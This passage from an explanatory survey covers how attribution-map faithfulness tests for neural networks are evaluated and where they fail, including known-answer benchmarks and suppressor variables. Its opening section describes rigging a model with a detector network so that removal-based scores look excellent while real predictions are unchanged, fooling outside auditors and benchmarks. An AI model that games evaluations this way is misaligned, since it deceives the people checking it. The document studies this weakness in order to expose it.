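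A second network was trained to recognise whether a text is complete, contains only the words an explanation marked, or lacks those words. Complete texts go to the original model, which answers as before. The system reports full confidence in the class the marked words were meant to explain if only those words are present, and zero confidence in it if they are missing. The table gives comprehensiveness on film reviews, where the F1 score stayed at 92.4 throughout.

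| Explanation | Original model | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the detector, even random words scored far better than LIME did without it. Sufficiency improved by only 0.05 on average, because the original model was already confident when given only the marked words.

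This is possible because the tests compare the model's output on a complete text with its output on the same text with parts removed. Users submit only complete texts, so the model's outputs on incomplete texts can be changed without affecting anything users see. The X-ray model could be rigged in the same way. If it output 0 whenever a grey square covered the lesion, Map 1's comprehensiveness would rise from 0.15 to 0.90, exceeding Map 2's 0.70. But the diagnosis of every real patient would still depend mainly on the hospital marker.

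The tests described the rigged system correctly, since its confidence does collapse when the marked words are missing, but people read the score as evidence about how the model handles complete texts. As with the decoy attack that Ju and colleagues describe, the danger is greatest for outside auditors. It also affects benchmarks that reward the highest score.

Training on masked texts does not necessarily prevent the problem. Hsia and colleagues also examined EVAL-X, which uses a separate network, trained on randomly masked texts, to evaluate the marked words. They obtained optimal EVAL-X scores with explanations that merely encoded the predicted label.

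### Why the tests disagree

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined removal tests with methods psychologists use to check questionnaires. A good questionnaire gives consistent results, and two questionnaires about the same trait should agree. The researchers applied three tests to a CIFAR-10 classifier: AOPC with the most important pixels first, AOPC with the least important first, and the correlation between each pixel's score and the effect of changing that pixel alone. They replaced pixels with the average colour or random colours, and compared four attribution methods with a map of the image's edges.

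Tomsett and colleagues measured consistency by treating each image as a rater that ranks the methods. They calculated Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if all the raters agree and 0 if they agree no more than by chance. They found that the tests could be unreliable for individual images, that details such as the replacement colour changed the results, and that the tests were not measuring the same thing. The method with the best average score may therefore score worse than others on a particular image. This doesn't necessarily mean the test is flawed, because one method may really explain some images better than another. Either way, the average is of little help to someone who relies on the map of a single X-ray.

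Poolpol and colleagues list the size of the removed patches among the choices that affect the result of a removal test. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) reports that changing how image patches were revealed raised a model's total response by roughly 80%. Most of the increase came from what the paper calls contradiction and fragility, and little from evidence, so a larger response doesn't necessarily mean a test has found more of what the model used.

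Better ways of filling the gaps left by removed parts can eliminate only some of the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues proved that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can contradict one another, using a model with four features that scores 20 points on the full input. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 points, respectively. The proof compares three maps, using each map's top two features to compute sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

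| Map | Scores for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different map wins each test. Map A wins on infidelity, scoring 0, because it gives the exact effect of removing each feature on its own. Map B wins when only the top two features are kept, since its features 2 and 3 produce 7 points and Map A's features 1 and 2 produce only 1. Map C wins when the top two features are removed, since losing its features 3 and 4 leaves only 1 point, the largest fall of the three. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, and the proof doesn't depend on the model failing on unfamiliar inputs.

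According to Shanklin and colleagues, anyone who designs such a test makes three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response, and how to combine the results. They describe eight existing tests in these terms, including the following four.

| Test | Altered inputs | Good response | Combining the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the marked parts | A large fall | Only one result |
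| Sufficiency | The marked parts alone | A small fall | Only one result |
| Infidelity | Random changes | The fall that the map predicts | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features removed | Larger falls where the map's scores add up to more | Correlation |

ROAR doesn't fit the scheme because it changes the model. Shanklin and colleagues also recognise that some disagreement is measurement error, as when two researchers approximate the same altered inputs differently. Rong and colleagues' results suggest that such errors can be large, since changing only how the removed parts were filled in raised the agreement between two removal orders from about 0 to 0.6.

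### Choosing a test for credit denials

Shanklin and colleagues try to justify these choices for US credit-denial notices, using a procedure proposed by Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo. The procedure compares the denied applicant with an approved reference applicant and uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among factors such as credit history. The notice then names the factors with the largest shares.

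An applicant who receives the notice wants to know why the bank refused the loan instead of approving it, and where the application fell short. These questions favour a reference close to the approval line. The official interpretation of the rules also supports one, since it gives as one example a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The procedure allows such a reference, but Nair and colleagues' illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure.

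Replacing an applicant's values can also create out-of-distribution inputs, such as a person with a new account and a decade of repayments. The procedure replaces related measures together, as one factor, which should make such combinations rarer.

The purpose gives less guidance when factors work together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the applicant's risk score by 4 points, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, independently. Shapley values give credit history and credit use 2 points each, so a notice that lists two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either named factor. If the figure for credit use was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

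Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this case, but it would miss two problems that are each enough to trigger a penalty, just as occlusion missed the interchangeable lesion and marker. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave open how to treat joint effects. A lender using Shapley values would still have to explain why an equal split should decide which reasons the applicant sees.

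## What tests with a known right answer show about both checks

Researchers who trust neither check alone build tests with a known right answer. They control the data, the network or both so that only certain parts of the input can affect the output, then check whether an attribution map highlights those parts. They often score the map with the same overlap measures as an annotation-based check, but the mask they compare it with is meant to cover everything the model could have used.

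### A watermark the model has to use

A shortcut planted in images, like a motif planted in a graph, provides a right answer only if the model needs it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) examined an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. The dataset's designers had treated the background as the right answer, but a model trained on the images was highly accurate when shown the background alone, the animal alone or both.

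Zhou and colleagues therefore make the other clues useless first. With X-rays, their procedure would go as follows:

1. Keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise.
2. Add a watermark to every image whose new label is "disease".
3. Train a classifier on these images and measure its accuracy on new images prepared in the same way.
4. Compare the result with the highest accuracy to expect without the watermark, which is the larger of r and 1 − r.
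5. If the classifier clearly exceeds this ceiling, compute the share of the map's total score that falls where the watermark can appear.

If r is 0.5, the new labels are random, so a classifier that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most 50%. Its chance of getting 95% of 200 test images right is less than one in 10⁴⁰. A classifier that does get 95% right must be relying on the watermark, so nearly all of the map's score should fall there.

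The right answer has to include every place where a mark could have appeared. Suppose images labelled positive have a watermark at the top edge and images labelled negative have one at the bottom. A model may use only the top edge and predict "negative" when there is no watermark there. A map that highlights the empty top edge of a negative image is then correct, so Zhou and colleagues count both edges as right for every image. This deals with the default-answer problem that Faber and colleagues found in graph networks.

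The test used photographs of easily confused bird species, with five kinds of alteration: a watermark, blur, noise, and changes in brightness or hue. Of 100 networks, 70 were more than 95% accurate. None of the five attribution methods consistently put nearly all its score in the right region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its score in regions that covered 40% of the image. The maps often detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence decided the answer. SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than small ones, although people most need a map for the shortcuts they would otherwise overlook.

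For text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The classifiers were over 97% accurate. Over 11 training runs, these words received an average of 10.3% of the attention, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the text. In another version, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label. Their share of the attention averaged 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points between runs, so models that were about equally accurate had very different attention maps.

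Zhou and colleagues conclude that attention can hardly serve as attribution. That is fair if the weights are read as scores for words. But the encoder was recurrent, so information about the articles may have spread to other positions, and the high weights may correctly show which positions the last stage used.

Sarpong and Commey describe a similar protocol in which Bastings and colleagues plant words that give away the label, then check that the trained model uses those words before scoring any map. Sarpong and Commey point out that human annotations alone cannot provide this kind of right answer.

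### Setting the weights by hand

Accuracy above the ceiling proves that a model uses something in the marked region, but not that it uses all of it. *AttributionLab* describes a case in which the relevant objects were both in the centre of the image and at its edge. A trained network reached 100% accuracy on the training images while using only the objects at the edge. A map that correctly left out the centre would have received a lower score.

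The researchers therefore set the weights of a network themselves. Each image has patches of several colours on a nearly black background, and the network must name the colour that covers the most pixels. To recognise a colour, it first has to recognise a number N, which takes a few ordinary network operations:

step(i, x) = max(0, x − i) − max(0, x − i − 1)

match(N, x) = step(N − 1, x) − step(N, x)

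For whole numbers, step(i, x) is 0 for x up to i and 1 for x above i, so match(N, x) is 1 only when x equals N. A pixel has the right colour if its red, green and blue values all match. Later layers count the matching pixels, so every pixel in a patch matters, and all pixels of one colour matter equally. Pixels of the named colour raise that colour's probability, and pixels of the other patch colours lower it.

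A method passed if its F1 score against the known pixels was at least 0.5. Several well-known methods passed only under certain conditions:

- Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed when they used the true background colour as the reference, but failed with pure black, a common default. The two colours differ by only 20 steps out of 255. With the true background as the reference, a background pixel doesn't change at all, so Integrated Gradients must give it zero. With black, it does change and can receive a score.
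- LIME scores whole segments of an image, and it passed or failed depending on the software that drew the segments.
- DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often confused those that raised the score with those that lowered it.
- Grad-CAM passed for the pixels that raised the score, after the researchers smoothed the right answer to suit its coarse maps.

The results for Integrated Gradients and occlusion matter most in practice, because nobody knows the correct reference colour for a real photograph, or whether there is one.

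Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), kept the trained weights but cut connections in the network. Their test, DiFull, arranges four photographs in a square, passes each through the network separately and gives each its own final classifier. The score for the top-left photograph therefore cannot depend on the other three. The top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, such as butterflies, so a method that highlights every butterfly when explaining the top-left score will wrongly highlight the bottom-right photograph too.

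Gradient-based methods and occlusion were nearly perfect, but this test is easy for such methods because changing a disconnected photograph doesn't change the score. RISE did poorly because its random masks reveal parts of several photographs at once, so it attributes some of the score to the disconnected ones.

Grad-CAM highlighted both butterflies because it averages gradients across the whole grid. Suppose one of the network's grids responds to wings and has the value 4 at each butterfly. The gradient is 1 in the top-left cell and 0 in the other three. Grad-CAM averages these into a weight of 0.25 and multiplies the whole grid by it, so both butterflies get a score of 1. Layer-CAM, a variant that skips the averaging, avoids this error.

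The error should not occur in the last layer of a network like DenseNet-121, where the gradient is the same in every cell. It is a real risk when a model treats positions differently, for instance if it responds to a hospital marker only in one corner.

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, a longer study with larger networks, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) added layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards from layer to layer. It did very well with the right settings. But it can give different maps for two networks that always produce the same outputs, and they show that one can rewrite a network so that LRP gives high scores to pixels with no influence. They call DiFull a necessary but not sufficient test. DiFull can prove that a highlight outside the connected photograph is wrong, but it provides no right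 answer for the pixels inside.

### Birds and shapes on neutral backgrounds

Setting weights by hand is impractical for a large network, but researchers can instead train ordinary networks on artificial images that they can alter cleanly. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses 50,500 rendered images of 50 invented bird species against random backgrounds. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The researchers can render any bird again without its beak, and the training set includes birds with missing parts, so such an image isn't out-of-distribution. If the remaining parts fit several species, the training label gives each of those species equal probability.

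A part's right importance is how much the score for the bird's species falls when that part is missing. This is a prediction-based check without grey holes. Like other checks that remove one part at a time, it can miss the importance of parts that can replace each other. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their right answer treats each part separately, which the real network may not do. To test whether a map is complete, they therefore work out every set of parts that is enough to identify the species and compare the map with the set it matches best instead. This way, a map isn't marked down for leaving out parts the network didn't need.

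They tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. The methods tended to find the important parts but ranked their importance poorly. Grad-CAM and RISE, whose maps are coarse, often left parts out. BagNet, a network that evaluates small image patches almost independently, scored best overall. That makes sense, because one number per region describes such a network better than it describes a network that combines regions in complicated ways. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues have extended the design to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and report significant limitations in nine widely used methods.

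In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) drew filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The six classes have the same mix of backgrounds, so the background cannot reveal the class. The right answer for an attribution map is the pixels of the shape. The networks were about 99% accurate on new backgrounds.

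Using the entire shape as the right answer probably scores maps that cover all of it too highly. A network can distinguish a triangle from a square by a single corner, and a faithful map might highlight only that corner. To recognise an empty circle, the network also has to detect that the inside is empty, but the inside counts as background.

### How removal tests rank maps against the known answer

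When the right answer is known, researchers can check both attribution maps and the tests used to evaluate them. If a removal test measures faithfulness, it should rank attribution methods in roughly the same order as their scores against the right answer.

*AttributionLab* made this comparison with two versions of its colour-counting network. One ignores any colour it wasn't built for. The other has extra channels that respond to unexpected colours and feed into later layers at random, which imitates a trained network's erratic response to unfamiliar inputs. The table gives the rank correlation between each removal test's ranking of methods and the ranking by the known answer. Sensitivity-N removes random groups of pixels and checks whether the fall in the score matches the sum of the removed pixels' values in the map.

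| Removal test | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network reacts erratically to them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N all got worse when unfamiliar colours disturbed the network, and insertion became useless. Even without the disturbance, insertion agreed only moderately with the known answer. This may be partly because the known-answer score uses the size of each value in the map, while insertion and deletion use only the order of the values. Sensitivity-N, which also uses the size, agreed best with the known answer.

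Domeniconi and colleagues examined Average Drop, a popular test that multiplies the image by the map and measures how far the class probability falls. The multiplication darkens regions where the map has low values, and a small fall counts as good. The test is flawed because a map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect score.

ADCC, a composite score, is meant to prevent this by combining Average Drop with two other measures. Complexity is the average value of the map and should be low. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a new map made from the darkened image, and should be high. ADCC is the harmonic mean of coherency, 1 minus complexity and 1 minus Average Drop. But a map with the value 0.5 almost everywhere can still score well. If the network recognises the half-dimmed picture as easily as the original, the three parts are 1, 0.5 and 1,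 and ADCC is 0.75. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, such a map scored about as well as real ones on both Average Drop and ADCC.

The paper's own composite, ARCC, replaces Average Drop with ROAD, which fills removed pixels from their neighbours. The half-grey map ranks almost all pixels equally, so removing those ranked most important has about the same effect as removing those ranked least important. Its ROAD score is therefore near zero, which lowers the harmonic mean too.

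They then ran ten attribution methods on four networks and correlated each test's scores with the known answers. Average Drop had the lowest correlation. ARCC had the highest correlation on the geometric shapes and was about equal to ROAD on FunnyBirds.

Two datasets and a simple counterexample provide strong evidence against Average Drop. ARCC's lead over ROAD is less convincing. ARCC rewards maps that highlight little, and many of the shapes are small, so compact maps have an advantage on the shape dataset whether or not they are more faithful. The agreement between ROAD and the FunnyBirds score is also partly expected, since both measure what happens when something is removed.

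Among the constructed cases, a human annotator's outline would be a reasonable standard for the geometric shapes. In Zhou and colleagues' watermarked photographs, however, the annotator would outline the bird, so a correct map highlighting the watermark would score poorly. Only someone who knew how the training images were made could tell the two cases apart.

### Features that help without being related to the label

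Knowing how the data were made may still not be enough, because a model can benefit from a feature that has no relation to the label. Statisticians call this a suppressor variable. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give a medical example. A blood marker reveals a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, while the disease is equally common in both. In the simplest version,

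x₁ = s + b, x₂ = b, y = s,

where s is the signal of disease, b is the normal level for the patient's sex, x₁ is the measured level, x₂ encodes the patient's sex, and y is what the model must predict. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which removes the baseline and leaves exactly s.

A doctor can't learn anything about the disease from x₂ alone. But if the doctor also knows that x₁ is 7, x₂ helps, because the signal is 2 if the normal level is 5, and 4 if the normal level is 3. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) explains that this happens because both the disease and the suppressor influence x₁.

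The two meanings of ground truth give different answers here because only x₁ is related to the disease, but the model uses both features. A removal test would detect that the model uses x₂. For example, if the normal levels are 5 and 3, replacing x₂ with the average of 4 changes the score of a patient with x₁ = 7 and x₂ = 5 from 2 to 3. The 12 features without signal in the demonstration by Hooker and colleagues were suppressors like x₂.

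Wilming and colleagues count only features related to the label as important. They made 8-by-8-pixel images with a class signal in the two left corners and a disturbance unrelated to the class in the two upper corners. A linear classifier can use the upper right corner to subtract the disturbance from the upper left. LIME, LRP and several other methods highlighted the upper right corner, which contained no class signal. Even when the classifier was almost perfectly accurate, LIME's median AUC for separating class-related pixels from the rest was only about 0.6. Methods that account for correlations between pixels came close to 1.

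These results are a good reason not to read a map as a list of causes or symptoms. A doctor who saw the patient's sex highlighted might wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) makes the same criticism of gradient-based methods, several of which return the coefficients when the model is linear.

But the results are poor evidence that the maps are unfaithful. The classifier did use the upper right corner, and a map that left this out would misdescribe the classifier. Wilming and colleagues also noticed a weakness in the winning methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution. The maps these methods made for single images closely resembled the average map over the whole dataset and hardly resembled the images they were supposed to explain.

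Suppressors may also complicate the watermark test. If the altered region is slightly brighter than it should be, a network can best detect the change by comparing the region with its surroundings. Zhou and colleagues count any score in the surroundings as an error because they are unrelated to the label, but the network may have used them. This could be one reason SHAP did better on watermarks, which a network can recognise without their surroundings, than on some other alterations.

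### From built cases to ordinary models

A single failure on a built model refutes the claim that a method works on every network of that type, but it doesn't show that the method fails on the network a hospital wants to buy. The *AttributionLab* network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and its colour detectors respond only within one step of an exact value. Trained networks usually respond more gradually, so gradients may describe them better. *AttributionLab* concedes that its network doesn't fully resemble a trained one, and it includes no tests on transformers.

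FunnyBirds avoids this problem by using standard trained networks. However, the same images and attribution methods produced different rankings on different networks, so a ranking from one network does not reliably predict the ranking on another. The simplicity of the pictures may matter less. When Hesse and colleagues added real photographs as backgrounds and textured the body parts, their results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore these additions.

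Known answers are harder to obtain inside language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests SHAP attributions to internal features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into simpler components. It uses 100 pairs of inputs that differ by a known edit. SHAP picked out the affected features hardly better than chance when the edit removed something (AUC 0.520), but did better when the edit inserted something (AUC 0.792). Image maps had similar trouble with missing watermarks. However, the model's output moved in the expected direction in only 77% of the removals and 70% of the insertions, so the right answer was itself uncertain.

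Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining a model, developers train a similar one that is certain to use a known feature and check that the planned attribution method finds it. The hospital with two conflicting maps of an X-ray could do this with its own images, random labels and a pasted marker. If the method behind Map 1 missed the marker and the method behind Map 2 found it, the hospital would have good reason to believe Map 2. The marker should be about as small and faint as the shortcuts that worry the hospital, because a method that finds a large watermark may still miss a small metal token.
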